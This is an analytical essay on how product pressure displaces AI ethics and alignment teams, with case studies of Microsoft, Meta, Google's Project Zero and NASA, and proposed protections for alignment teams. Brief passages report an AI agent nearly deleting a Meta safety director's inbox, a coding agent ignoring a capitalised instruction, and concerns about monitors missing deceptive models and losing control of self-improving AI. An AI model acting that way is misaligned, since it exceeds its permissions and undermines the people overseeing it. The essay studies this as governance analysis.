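Montgomery told his staff what the company was putting first, which makes this closer to an honest change of priorities than most crowding out. But he said the ethics work would continue in another form, not that it mattered less, so nobody had to defend losing it. The commercial case for speed was also easy to state, because Microsoft had told investors that every percentage point of the search market it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year. An ethics team has no comparable figure for its work.

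The people who remained said there were too few of them to carry out their plans. On 6 March 2023, about five months after the reorganisation, Montgomery told them that Microsoft was eliminating the team after all. The company was laying off 10,000 people at the time, so general cost-cutting may explain the elimination, but it does not explain the October transfers, which had already taken most of the team. For an alignment team, a cut like October's may be more dangerous than elimination, because its manager can truthfully say that the team still exists.

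### A policy office and a design team

Microsoft replied that its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's rules and principles for AI, still existed. It said that over six years it had added people in that office and across its product teams who were accountable for putting the principles into practice. Meyer (2023), in *Microsoft’s A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal*, also quotes the company praising the closed team's "trailblazing work". Microsoft's claim may well be true, but the number could have grown over six years even with a sharp cut in the last six months, and an engineer can be accountable for a principle while spending very little time on it.

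Unlike a team of designers, a policy office can write one rule for every product in the company, including products whose managers would never consult an ethicist. It is also less exposed to any single launch, because its staff do not work for the group launching the product. But a general rule may mean little to the person designing a particular feature. A former member of Ethics and Society told Platformer that people would read the office's principles and not know how they applied. The team's job was to show them, and to make rules where none existed.

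For example, the team tested Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from written prompts, and found that a prompt with only an artist's name and a medium, such as painting or photography, could produce images almost indistinguishable from the artist's own. Finding this required someone to work with the product. The team suggested blocking the names of living artists and setting up a marketplace for their work. Employees say Microsoft did neither before it launched the tool in several test countries, but Microsoft says it changed the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns.

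If the employees are right, the team could find a problem and propose a fix but could not make a product manager adopt it. The memo warned of damage to artists and to Microsoft's brand, and the risk to the brand was probably the argument most likely to persuade that manager. A policy office might have been able to require the fix if someone had told it about the problem in time. Microsoft needed both the team and a policy office, but it closed the team, which depended on a product group for its staff.

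AI companies similarly divide the work between their safety frameworks and their researchers. A framework can require adequate supervision of a powerful model before release, but researchers still have to find out whether a given monitor would catch a model that was deceiving it. If a company kept its framework but lost those researchers, outsiders would see little difference.

Microsoft clearly kept writing rules. The people who moved in October 2022 probably went on to do product work, since that was Montgomery's stated plan, but nobody has reported what they did next. The team's own work of advising across products and thinking beyond the next launch appears to have stopped. Platformer counted three other groups at Microsoft that worked on AI risk, and one of them may have taken on part of that work. But members of the team said the company's leaders had become less interested in long-term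 thinking as they tried to ship before their rivals.

### Meta's Responsible AI team

Meta had already moved its Responsible AI team once before breaking it up. The team had belonged to a central AI division, a structure that Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, thought made it hard to turn machine learning into marketable applications. *Meta Decentralizes AI Effort* describes how Meta put its AI teams under the departments that built its main products. Responsible AI, which worked on reducing bias in the company's models, went to a department that made tools for nonprofits. Some of its members lost their jobs in layoffs earlier in 2023, before the breakup, according to TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team*.

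For the British government's AI Safety Summit at the start of November 2023, Meta wrote that it continued to invest in its Responsible AI team, which supported work on privacy, fairness, accountability and transparency. Within about three weeks, Meta had disbanded the team. Verdict's *Meta disbands Responsible AI team to focus more on generative AI* (2023) reported that most of its members moved to the group that built generative-AI products and the rest to AI infrastructure. Meta had not said how much it was investing or for how long, so it did not break a specific promise.

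Meta spokesperson Jon Carvill said the former members would keep supporting responsible-AI work across the company, according to International Business Times UK's *Meta Splits Up Its Responsible AI Team*. He also said the change would help Meta scale to meet future demands. In *Meta Disbands Responsible AI Team*, McKay accepted that the change could bring responsible practices closer to product development but doubted that this would replace a dedicated team's oversight. Montgomery had made the same case for moving people into product groups at Microsoft, and OpenAI later gave a similar reason for dispersing its Superalignment researchers.

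The evidence here supports the second outcome, that most of the work turned into product work. Some former members may well have kept testing for bias, and done it more effectively beside the engineers who could fix it. But a product manager now set their priorities, and Carvill's assurance is the only sign that the rest of their work continued.

### FAIR loses its independence

Like an alignment team, FAIR works on long-term projects that no product depends on. In 2025 it was about a decade old, and its founder, Yann LeCun, was Meta's chief AI scientist. It was therefore the research group at Meta most likely to have the prestige to resist product pressure.

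In May 2025 Meta split its main AI organisation into smaller teams to speed up product development. FAIR stayed outside the new structure but lost a multimedia team to AGI Foundations, one of the new groups, according to Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (2025). That summer, after a disappointing response to its Llama 4 models, Meta created Meta Superintelligence Labs and put Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, in charge as chief AI officer. By August FAIR was one of the new organisation's four teams, according to Built In's *Inside Meta Superintelligence Labs*.

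FAIR's purpose did not officially change. Outlook Business' *Meta Splits AI Group into Four Teams to “Accelerate” Push Toward Superintelligence* reported that FAIR would continue with long-term projects and basic science, while Wang would lead TBD Lab, the team building Meta's large language models. Wang was therefore responsible for both FAIR and a team that might want FAIR's people and processors.

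In October 2025 Wang announced about 600 layoffs across FAIR, the infrastructure units and some product jobs, but not in TBD Lab, where many of the summer's expensive recruits worked. Reporter.gr's *Meta*, a Greek report that draws on CNBC, put the remaining staff at just under 3,000, so Meta had cut roughly a sixth of the organisation. The number of layoffs at FAIR is not public. Some employees lost access to internal systems immediately and did not work during their notice period, which leaves little opportunity to hand over a research project.

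According to CNBC's sources, people at Meta considered the AI unit bloated, and FAIR had been competing for compute with groups closer to products. Most accounts of lost safety teams don't report competition for compute this directly. But urgent product work was probably not the only cause of the cuts. TBD Lab also did research, and the sources thought it was spared because Mark Zuckerberg had more confidence in his new recruits than in longer-serving staff. Theories of displacement that focus on deadlines and emergencies miss that a research team can also lose its place to another research team the chief executive prefers.

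LeCun left in November 2025. NDTV's *Mark Zuckerberg 'Sidelining' Meta's Highest-Paid Executive* says he quit rather than report to Wang, while *Meta Superintelligence Labs*, an encyclopedia entry, says only that he left to start a company. Both may be true. With his departure, FAIR lost its best-known defender within six months of losing its separate position.

Rob Fergus still led FAIR in June 2026, when it was due to receive a new senior researcher. Its long-term work therefore continued, but with fewer people and under an executive responsible for building models. Some projects must have ended with the layoffs, but there is no public list of them.

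### Who works on alignment at Meta in 2026

Meta's lab has a director of safety and alignment. 404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety* reported that she had to stop an AI agent from deleting her inbox. Meta also has the combined preparedness, red-teaming and alignment team that it told the Future of Life Institute about. The reporting lines below are those that Meta or journalists have made public.

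| Team or people | Main work | Reports to |
|---|---|---|
| Director of Alignment and Risk | Risk assessments, safeguards and safety reports for new models | Chief AI officer |
| Preparedness, red-teaming and alignment team | Testing and alignment of frontier models | Not stated |
| Safety Alignment team, possibly part of the same group | Training models to follow Meta's safety policies | Not stated, but inside Meta Superintelligence Labs |
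| Bo Li and Dawn Song, hired in June 2026, since let go | Security of AI agents | Nat Friedman, who leads products and applied research |
| Sanmi Koyejo, hired with them, since let go | Security of AI agents | Rob Fergus, head of FAIR |

The director's position comes from Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the company's rules for catastrophic risks, including loss of control over a model. The director reports to the chief AI officer, Wang, who reports to Zuckerberg. This reporting line is short, but nearly 30 people reported directly to Wang in January 2026, according to The Information. Meeting each of them for half an hour a week would take him almost 15 hours. NDTV reported that a reorganisation in March moved some of his researchers to other executives and reduced his influence. If so, it may have weakened the director too.

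Under the framework, the chief AI officer must ensure that the director has enough staff, money and compute for state-of-the-art risk assessment and mitigation. Few AI companies have put anything like this in writing. Meta's framework names someone responsible for providing the compute, which OpenAI's 2023 pledge did not do, but unlike that pledge it doesn't specify an amount. Wang also needs the same processors for Meta's models, and he would largely decide whether the director had enough. An employee who thought Wang was breaking the rule could report it, anonymously if necessary. Wang receives such reports, but so does an internal governance group, which is some protection.

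The larger limitation is that the resources are for risk assessment and mitigation, which mostly concern models that Meta is about to release, so the promise does little for long-term alignment research. This work is sensible product safety, and it follows the release schedule. Meta published the framework on 8 April 2026, the day it released Muse Spark, the new lab's first model. *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) presented both the framework and the model's safety report. When Meta later let outside developers build agents on Muse Spark 1.1, it tested the model again for the risks this added, as its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* describes.

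Meta's job advertisement for an *AI Research Scientist* on its Safety Alignment team begins with the safe development of superintelligent AI, but the duties it lists are more immediate. Recruits would fine-tune models to follow Meta's safety policies, build datasets and monitoring tools, and integrate their work into Meta's products. Meta prefers people with experience in the "rapid hotfixing of model vulnerabilities". Recruits would also develop new alignment techniques, so the job may leave some room for research. An advertisement can't show how people actually spend their time, but this one mostly describes product safety, even though it was Meta's chance to attract long-term researchers.

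Meta has an alignment team in name, but public evidence suggests it works mainly on current models. There is little sign, in Meta's few published safety papers or elsewhere, that the company ever did much long-term alignment research, so it would be wrong to conclude that product work displaced it.

Wang himself seems worried about the longer term, and he has more power than almost anyone to create a team to work on it. In November 2026 he wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of AI that improves itself without limits, and that the industry had to do more than make progress on safety and alignment. The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* noted that he did not say whether Meta was on the "default path" he was warning about.

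In June 2026 Meta tried to bring in expertise by hiring Li, Song and Koyejo, the founders of the security start-up Virtue AI, and some of their staff. Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026) quotes an internal post that described safety as foundational as Meta shipped AI products to billions of people and built more capable agents. Meta placed two of the founders under its head of products and the third under FAIR, so the group did not join as a single team under one manager.

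By 2 October Meta was letting the Virtue AI recruits go. *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* (Gold, 2026) reports that Andy Stone, a spokesperson, said the arrangement had not worked out as planned and blamed clashing work styles. He added that the lab remained focused on safety, alignment and frontier risk. It is unclear from his explanation whether the disagreement was about the safety work itself. The recruits had been at Meta for little more than three months, too short for most research projects and barely long enough to learn how a large company trains its models.

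## Google's Project Zero and NASA's technical authority

Microsoft's Ethics and Society team could find a problem in a product but could not make the product's manager fix it. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, cannot force fixes either, yet companies repair nearly all the flaws it reports. After losing the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, NASA instead gave some of its engineers the right to refuse. Project Zero and NASA's arrangement were both meant to keep specialists free of product or schedule pressure, and both have existed long enough to have a track record.

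### A team that chooses its own targets

In 2009 hackers associated with the Chinese government broke into Google through an unpatched flaw in Microsoft's Internet Explorer 6. Hackett (2017), in *Google's Elite Hacker SWAT Team vs. Everyone*, reports that Google co-founder Sergey Brin wondered why his company's security should depend on other companies' products. Some Google staff already spent part of their time looking for flaws in outside software. According to Evans (2014), who recruited the Project Zero team, the success of that work led Google to announce the full-time team in July 2014. He promised that its researchers would spend all their time on security across the internet, "in the open and without distraction".

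Evans set almost no limits on targets, except that many people should depend on the software. Ben Hawkes, who later led the team, called researchers' freedom to follow their own agendas its key innovation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#BHUSA*. In *Project Zero*, his slides for a conference talk, Hawkes (2019) wrote that curiosity had led to important results more often than he expected. One researcher's attempt to get around a single defence in an operating system led to the discovery of Spectre and Meltdown, processor flaws that changed how the industry thought about chip security. Another researcher spent about six and a half months on the Wi-Fi chips in phones and showed that an attacker could take over a device without its owner doing anything. A team responsible for next month's release would have had trouble justifying either project.

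Other teams secure Google's own products. When Project Zero finds a flaw in Chrome or Android, it reports it through the same channel as an outside researcher would and applies the same deadline. It also does not warn Google early about flaws in other companies' software that Google uses, which Project Zero (2019) admits can make things "a little awkward at the office". Its researchers often suggest fixes, but the software's maker is responsible for them. A serious discovery therefore creates urgent work mostly for others, whereas most safety teams in AI companies have to respond to other people's emergencies.

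Google has a commercial interest in Project Zero's work. People who feel safe online see more of its advertisements, and a flaw in a rival's product may damage the rival. Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed 44 reports still within their deadline on 3 November 2026, and 33 of them concerned Apple's software. A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025) observed that Google benefits when the team reduces confidence in competitors, but that half the flaws then listed were in Google's own products. The large number of Apple reports may come from one productive line of research, since most of them involve software for reading images.

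### The 90-day deadline

For more than a decade before 2014, Google's researchers generally let the maker of the software decide when a flaw became public. Many fixes took over six months, and some flaws were never fixed. Project Zero replaced this with a deadline. It sends the maker a detailed technical description of the flaw and publishes the details if the maker has not released a fix within 90 days, or within seven days if attackers are already using the flaw.

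Because the date is known in advance, a researcher does not have to persuade each company separately that the matter is urgent. The rule also makes it harder for a company to ask for an exception. In February 2017, for example, Tavis Ormandy of Project Zero discovered that the internet company Cloudflare was leaking its customers' private data. Google and Cloudflare agreed to announce the leak on a Tuesday. Cloudflare asked for more time, and the date slipped to Thursday before Google refused to wait any longer. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, told Hackett that his company had initially lost about a month of growth because of the leak, but that in retrospect Project Zero had been right about the timing.

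Project Zero has changed the rule several times, usually after complaints or because users were slow to install repairs.

| Year | Rule |
|---|---|
| 2014 | Publication after 90 days at the latest |
| 2015 | Up to 14 extra days if a repair is nearly ready |
| 2020 | Publication after the full 90 days by default, even if the repair comes early |
| 2021 | 90 days for the repair, then 30 days for users to install it |
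| 2025 | In addition, the product and the date of the report become public within about a week |
| November 2026 | Publication 90 days after the report, repaired or not, falling to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028 |

Project Zero added the 14 extra days after a backlash over its publishing some flaws just before companies such as Microsoft, which releases security updates monthly, were due to repair them. Changes like this applied to everyone. Individual exceptions are much rarer. Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* reports five in 12 years, all of them on a public list. OpenAI published no such list of exceptions to its 20% compute pledge.

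By 2019 most companies that dealt with Project Zero accepted its 90-day deadline as an industry standard, according to Motherboard's *How Google Changed the Secretive Market for the Most Dangerous Hacks*. The team then had around a dozen researchers. Microsoft's similar programme for finding flaws in other companies' software was six years older, but nobody worked on it full time. It never became as well known, which is some evidence that reserving people's time is valuable, although Google's team also had famous researchers and a more aggressive policy.

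### What the repair figures show

Project Zero says that by July 2025 companies had repaired 95.5% of reported flaws "under deadline", including repairs made during a 14-day extension to the original 90 days. Of the 1,927 flaws reported since the extension became available, companies repaired 1,629 (about 85%) within 90 days and another 238 during the extension.

Schoen (2022) published more detailed figures for flaws that the team reported between 2019 and 2021 and that companies had since repaired.

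| Maker | Repaired within 90 days | Average days to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 73 of 84 | 69 |
| Microsoft | 61 of 80 | 83 |
| Google | 53 of 56 | 44 |
| Linux | 24 of 25 | 25 |
| Oracle | 3 of 7 | 109 |
| All makers | 294 of 346 | 61 |

The average repair took 67 days in 2019, 54 in 2020 and 52 in 2021. Schoen warns that the samples are small and that researchers' choice of targets can move the average as much as companies' behaviour can. Schoen's yearly figures cover four large makers and combine the rest as "others". If each group had kept its 2019 share of the reports, the 2021 average would have been about 53 days, so a shift between the groups doesn't explain the improvement. But the figures do support part of the warning, because about two-thirds of the fall comes from the "others", whose average dropped from 63 days to 29, and these were not necessarily the same companies in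 both years.

The figures also lack a comparison with flaws that had no deadline. Project Zero says one company became 40% faster over seven years, and that another doubled the frequency of its security updates in response to the policy. It names neither company. Schoen acknowledges that companies may give the team's reports special treatment because they know the reports are reliable and will be published. In that case, the figures would show that the team has influence, but not that software in general is getting repaired faster.

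### Project Zero in 2026

Google's own products are the hardest test of whether publicity gets flaws repaired. On 3 November 2026, six flaws were past their deadline without a repair, five of them in Google's Pixel phones or Android. Two of the Pixel flaws dated from 17 March, 231 days earlier, and under the rule then in force their details should have been public since June. The team was willing to embarrass its employer, which is good evidence of independence, but it could not get Google to repair the phones. Five flaws are too few to establish a trend, and the page doesn't explain the delays.

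Ten days later, Silvanovich (2026) announced the new rule in *Policy and Disclosure* and gave AI as the reason. Language models help attackers find flaws faster and work out from a repair what it was meant to fix, so the 30 days for installing repairs no longer protected users much. Project Zero was finding several flaws a week in software where it had once found a few a year, and its researchers often had to exchange several messages with a company to agree on whether a flaw was repaired. Under the new rule, whether a flaw is repaired no longer affects the publication date, so the team can automate much of the process. This is a sensible way to keep administrative work from crowding out the team's other work, since the administrative work would otherwise have grown as the team's tools improved. The team is also closer to AI research than it used to be. Willis (2025) describes Big Sleep,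 a joint project with Google DeepMind that reports flaws under the same transparency policy.

Software makers raised two objections that Silvanovich treats as serious. A very short deadline could lead them to fix the flaws Project Zero reported before more dangerous ones that had no deadline, and companies that saw no chance of meeting it might stop trying. The first objection is another case of March and Simon's law, since Project Zero's deadline would drive out other work. She answered both by shortening the deadline in stages. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins still expects some maintainers to "burn out and give up", according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*. This seems a fair worry for volunteers who maintain free software, because the deadline gives them more work but no help.

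An older criticism is that publishing a flaw helps attackers. In 2019 Hawkes told Motherboard that turning a report into a working attack took substantial further research, and that the few people able to do it could probably find flaws of their own. Silvanovich's account of what AI can do makes Hawkes's defence much weaker. But it also weakens the case for secrecy, because an attacker with a good model may find the flaw before day 90.

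Project Zero's independence has annoyed governments too. In 2021 Google's security teams exposed and shut down a hacking operation that turned out to be a Western government's counterterrorism work. corbet (2021), in *Google’s top security teams unilaterally shut down a counterterrorism operation*, summarises the justification that others would eventually use the same flaws, whoever was using them now. Reasonable people could disagree in a particular case, but a team that made exceptions for friendly governments would soon be negotiating all its deadlines.

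### What the Columbia board found

Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003 as it returned to Earth, and its seven astronauts died. During the launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and damaged the left wing. The shuttle's written requirements did not allow the tank to shed such debris. But foam had come off on most earlier flights for which usable pictures existed, and managers had come to regard the loss as a maintenance problem. While Columbia was in orbit, some engineers tried to get pictures of the wing, but managers turned them down.

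The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported in August 2003 that NASA's safety staff depended for resources on the shuttle programme they were supposed to check and could not carry out detailed analyses of their own. In meetings, they had to either accept the programme's analysis or argue against people who had more data. The board concluded that cost and schedule pressure could influence safety decisions without anyone intending it. This is close to crowding out, except that the safety staff kept their jobs and titles but lost their influence over decisions.

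The board recommended an independent technical authority for the shuttle. It would be responsible for the technical requirements and be the only body able to grant waivers, the formal permissions to fly without meeting a requirement. It would also decide which events counted as anomalies and verify for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or programme cost. The board took some of its ideas from the US Navy, whose nuclear-reactor and submarine-safety programmes kept technical approval separate from the people running the projects.

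### What NASA built, and why it changed it

NASA made its chief engineer the independent technical authority. He delegated his powers through "warrants" to engineers, each responsible for a system such as the shuttle or for a technical discipline. These engineers could refuse a waiver, and the programme did not control their funding. In 2005 Nancy Leveson and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology simulated the arrangement with the same family of models that Repenning had used for firefighting. In most of their runs the arrangement kept risk down for a long time, but in the others it gained influence quickly and then collapsed.

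The warrant system lasted little more than a year in its original form. Michael Griffin, who became NASA's administrator in April 2005, wanted technical authority to run through the agency's ordinary engineering organisations. The warrants had created a second chain of command alongside the engineering directors at NASA's centres, who employed most of the specialists, and it wasn't always clear who had the final say. From 2006 NASA replaced the system with three lines of authority, for engineering, safety and health. Centre directors became responsible for much of the work. Programme managers still didn't pay for the people who checked them, but those people now worked in organisations that depended partly on the programmes' success.

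Griffin's reason resembles Simon's warning about isolated planners. An engineer who works with the shuttle every day knows more about it than a distant official with a warrant, but she also has more reason to want the next flight to go ahead. NASA gave up some independence for expertise and clearer management, and it is hard to say whether the agency got the balance right.

A dispute in June 2006 shows how the authority worked. NASA's chief engineer and chief safety officer declined to endorse the launch of the shuttle Discovery because they were worried about foam on parts of the tank. Griffin overruled them, arguing that if foam damaged the shuttle, the crew could shelter on the International Space Station. The two officials did not appeal, since they agreed that the danger was mainly to the vehicle. Discovery flew in July and returned safely, though that doesn't prove Griffin was right.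 Unlike in 2003, when engineers' worries never properly reached the top of the agency, its head had to overrule two named officials on the record.

Fourteen years after the Columbia accident, NASA managers had again combined technical authority with programme responsibilities, although the rules on independence were still in force. In 2017 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the organisation developing NASA's new rocket, crew capsule and ground systems. It found that some officials held both roles, which gave them competing interests and could impair their judgement. The office cited the Columbia board's findings and recommended that NASA separate the roles, but NASA only partly agreed.

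### Limits of the comparisons

A security researcher can usually prove a flaw by writing a program that exploits it. The company then knows what to repair, and Project Zero can set its 90-day deadline. An alignment researcher may suspect that a training method will fail on a much stronger model, but she cannot demonstrate this on a model that doesn't exist, and nobody would know what counted as a repair. The deadline would work only for faults in current models, so a lab that copied it might draw its alignment researchers toward those faults.

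Even Project Zero finds it hard to measure how well it is achieving its larger purpose of making attacks harder. Hawkes did not consider the number of flaws a satisfactory measure. He preferred to ask whether an equivalent attack took longer to build than it had a year earlier, and concluded in 2019 that attacks had become harder "but not hard". Project Zero could justify its freedom with steady, visible results while progress toward its main goal remained uncertain, but a long-term alignment team may have to ask for the same freedom without such results.

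Google also loses little when Project Zero embarrasses Apple or Microsoft. A lab's alignment team mainly studies its employer's models, often before release, so the company would have to let it publish findings that could delay a product or reveal a secret. The late Pixel repairs suggest that publication alone may not be enough to get problems fixed on time. Project Zero has influence, but Hawkes described its members as "advocates more than decision makers".

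The shuttle programme needed the agreement of NASA's engineers to depart from a written requirement, so they had more than influence. No comparable document lists the requirements for an AI system more capable than its makers, so an alignment researcher has no requirement to refuse to waive. An AI company's safety framework is the nearest equivalent, which makes NASA's technical authority a better model for the people who approve releases than for a long-term research team. The power to block launches could even harm such a team's research, because someone on the team would have to review every launch. Rohin Shah's team at Google DeepMind only advises, so it at least avoids that duty.

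The part of NASA's response most like a research group is the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, which the agency set up in 2003 to do independent tests and analyses. It has its own experts, is funded separately from the programmes it examines, and gives advice instead of approving flights. As NASA intended, it spends most of its time on problems in current projects, often at a programme's request. Independent funding has therefore protected the centre's judgement but hasn't given it a long-term research programme.

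## Terms that protect a new alignment team and signs that it is being displaced

Separate funding alone does not produce long-term research, so a company that wants such research from an alignment team has to decide what the team is for as well as who pays for it. The best time to decide is before the team starts, when there is no launch or incident to argue about and the researchers the company wants to hire can still turn the job down. The terms below draw on what worked or failed in the cases, but nobody has tested the whole set in an AI lab.

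### Scope and posts

A written scope states what the team does and what it leaves to others. It might read: "The team studies how to train, supervise and test models whose work people cannot reliably check. Release tests, safeguards for current models and incident response belong to other teams." When a product manager asks for help, the team's leader can point to the scope instead of arguing about whose work matters more. OpenAI's 20% pledge shows why the wording should be precise, since executives later said that the compute promised to superintelligence alignment covered all kinds of safety work. But a narrow scope also makes it harder for the team to change direction. Google DeepMind's alignment researchers had defensible reasons for moving closer to Gemini, and a narrow scope would have held them back until someone rewrote it.

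Excluding all work that also makes models more capable would harm an alignment team. Training models on people's ratings, for example, made them more useful as well as safer, so a team under this rule could not have developed the method. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) does count work with both safety and capability benefits as capabilities research, but for a different purpose. It proposes that AI companies publish how they use their compute so that outsiders can verify a slowdown. The rule makes sense there because a company could otherwise hide progress under a safety label.

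Reserved posts fix the size of the team and oblige the company to replace anyone who leaves. They guard against what happened to Microsoft's Ethics and Society team, which a reorganisation cut from about 30 people to seven while its manager could still say that the team existed. But another team could use the money for an unfilled post, so a leader who fears losing the post may hire a weak candidate. Letting a post stay open for a year without penalty would remove most of that temptation.

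### Compute

A company can promise its alignment team a fixed amount of compute or a share of whatever it has at the time. A fixed amount becomes a smaller share as the company grows, which was one weakness of OpenAI's 20% pledge. Anthropic's spending on compute grows about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Compute grows even faster than spending if chips do more per dollar each year.

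A guaranteed share of compute grows with the total, but it can grow faster than the team's ability to use it. If total compute quadruples each year while the team grows by 25%, each researcher has 3.2 times as much after one year and about ten times as much after two. Twenty people may not be able to use that much well unless AI agents run many of the experiments. A share is still the better choice for research that needs the newest models, provided the team can return compute it doesn't need without losing its claim to the full share later.

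The promise also has to specify the total from which the share is calculated. Dean and Larsen illustrate the disclosure they have in mind with invented figures.

| Use of compute | Share of total |
|---|---|
| Research that makes models more capable | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the conversations later feed into training | 2% |
| Idle | 7% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% |
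| Other research, including safety | 4% |

This company could say that it devotes 4% of its compute to safety research. It could also exclude compute that serves customers or sits idle and report 4/68, or about 6% of its research compute. If it counted the misuse classifiers too, it could announce 8% for safety. All three figures are true, and a team that had negotiated for "8% for safety" might get half of what it expected.

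Reporters have already disagreed about what Anthropic's compute figures measure and what counts as safety. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that the public should be able to track compute allocation, and the company published the 6% figure for safety's share of its research compute in July. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) describes a second figure, 12%, as safety's share of the research compute that AI agents direct. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes it as the agents' share of all research compute. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, wrote that between 6% and 12% of computing resources went to "safety monitoring", although Infobae lists alignment,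 interpretability and evaluations under the same heading. Infobae also reports Anthropic's caveat that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so a low share does not prove neglect.

A company can reserve processors that only the alignment team can release, or it can require the team to request compute, in which case executives weigh each experiment against everything else they want to run. OpenAI's refusals of the Superalignment team's requests are the obvious argument for a reserve. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post in the Tech Trenches newsletter, describes a coding agent that ignored an instruction written in capitals, and concludes that agents can ignore rules but not restrictions built into the code. A lab could likewise build the team's share into the software that assigns jobs to processors, so that the share wouldn't depend on anyone remembering a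 promise during a busy week. The main objection to a reserve is that it can leave processors unused.

Processors are also of little use to researchers who aren't allowed to run the newest model on them. Mathur reports that Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Other labs have similar security reasons to limit access. The terms should therefore name the team members who have clearance, so that they don't have to reapply for each model.

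### Reporting lines and research transfer

| The team reports to | Benefit | Cost | A case in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of research | Close to the people who train models | The same executive may want its staff for the next model | OpenAI's 2026 merger gave a former alignment head influence over training |
| Head of safety | A manager who understands the work, with colleagues who handle current attacks | That manager has most of the emergencies | At Google DeepMind in 2024, Gemini Safety did most of the work on current attacks |
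| Chief executive | A direct route for objections | Little of the executive's time, and dependence on one person | NASA's chief engineer could object to a launch before the agency's head |

Moving a team far from research can seriously weaken it. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports that Google is moving its 90-person AI responsibility team out of Google DeepMind and into global affairs, raising fears about the team's access, independence and ability to detect threats. It is not an alignment team, and the move is too recent to show whether those fears are justified. But long-term alignment researchers depend even more on access to models, so a policy department would be a poor place for them.

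A new alignment team should probably report to the head of research for daily matters, as long as someone who isn't responsible for a launch can settle disputes over staff and compute. Internal auditors have a similar arrangement. Under their profession's standards, a chief auditor answers to the board on the substance of the work and to management on administration, and the board approves the auditor's budget and any dismissal. An AI company's board could have the same say over an alignment team's positions, compute and leader. Directors have limited time and mostly can't judge experiments, so they should not choose the team's projects. The comparison is imperfect because an auditor needs distance from management, while alignment researchers also need the people who train models to adopt their methods.

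The terms need a route for transferring the alignment team's research to the training group. One version would require the training group to name an engineer to receive the team's finished methods. Within 60 days, the engineer would either try each method on a real model or explain in writing why not. Google DeepMind's probes, which went from an interpretability team into Gemini's protections, suggest that a standing arrangement like this is worth having. The arrangement takes up the training group's time, and it may tempt researchers to choose problems whose solutions are easy to adopt. Limiting it to a few methods a year would reduce both problems.

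### Publication, and changes to the terms

A right to publish and to talk to outside researchers helps a team check its work and attract recruits, but a careless paper could reveal company secrets to a rival or a thief. OpenAI's dispute with the three safety researchers it fired shows the conflict that unclear limits can cause. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that one of them, Balesni, said he was told he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. OpenAI denies the researchers' allegations, but it had approved some contact with such organisations, letting METR and Redwood Research examine internal records of the Hugging Face attack.

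Whoever was right, a written list of approved contacts, channels and subjects would have protected both sides. The company could let the team publish papers by default, unless a reviewer objects within 30 days on listed grounds, such as security or another company's secrets. Embarrassment to the company or a product delay would not be grounds for objection.

These terms offer little protection if an executive can change them alone and without warning. They should require the chief executive and the board's safety committee to agree on any change, give the team 90 days' notice and record a reason. The company's leaders would lose some flexibility, and the recorded reason may be bland. But a dated notice might have spared outsiders the dispute over whether OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team.

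Outsiders also need some reason to believe what a company tells them about its terms. Tech Trenches points out that only Anthropic's documents establish when the company planned its next training run and when it delayed it. The author still believes the company postponed something, because Anthropic mentioned the delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Dean and Larsen want companies to use that kind of risk deliberately by reporting compute, first in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, and later in financial disclosures or under a regulation with real penalties. They expect chief executives and boards would then check the figures internally for fear of signing something untrue. A company could disclose the alignment team's staff positions and compute in the same way.

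*The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by thezvi, criticizes written terms more bluntly. It concludes that people determined to game a rule will manage it, and that there is no hope without a strong safety culture. Written terms won't stop such people, but they can still help, because most crowding out happens without anyone trying to game a rule. For example, a manager who values alignment research borrows two people because a launch is late, then forgets about them. If she has to ask someone, sign a form and give a return date, she may well ask for one person or find somebody else.

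### What staff loans cost

The following figures are illustrative. A team of 20 researchers who each work 48 weeks a year supplies 960 person-weeks. Suppose the company makes four releases a year, and for each one it borrows five of them for six weeks. The loans cost

4 × 5 × 6 = 120 person-weeks,

or 12.5% of the year. A researcher who has been away for six weeks also has to rerun old experiments and remember what she was doing. If that takes two weeks, the loans cost 4 × 5 × 8 = 160 person-weeks, or 16.7%.

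Suppose one borrowed researcher per release never returns, because the product group offers a promotion or the next deadline is already close. With one release a quarter, a team of 20 shrinks to 16 after a year. If each loan begins at the start of a quarter, the first of the four researchers is missing for the whole year and the last for one quarter.

| Assumption | Person-weeks lost | Share of 960 |
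|---|---|---|
| Loans alone | 120 | 12.5% |
| With two weeks to restart | 160 | 16.7% |
| With one person per release not returning | 248 | 25.8% |

The team starts the next year with 768 person-weeks instead of 960, so the same four loans would take 20.8% of its time, even if everyone came back.

Averages may understate the problem. If the product group asks for the same five people each time, because they are the ones who know how to test a model, each of them loses 32 of 48 weeks. Any project that one of them leads has effectively stopped, even though the team as a whole still has five-sixths of its time.

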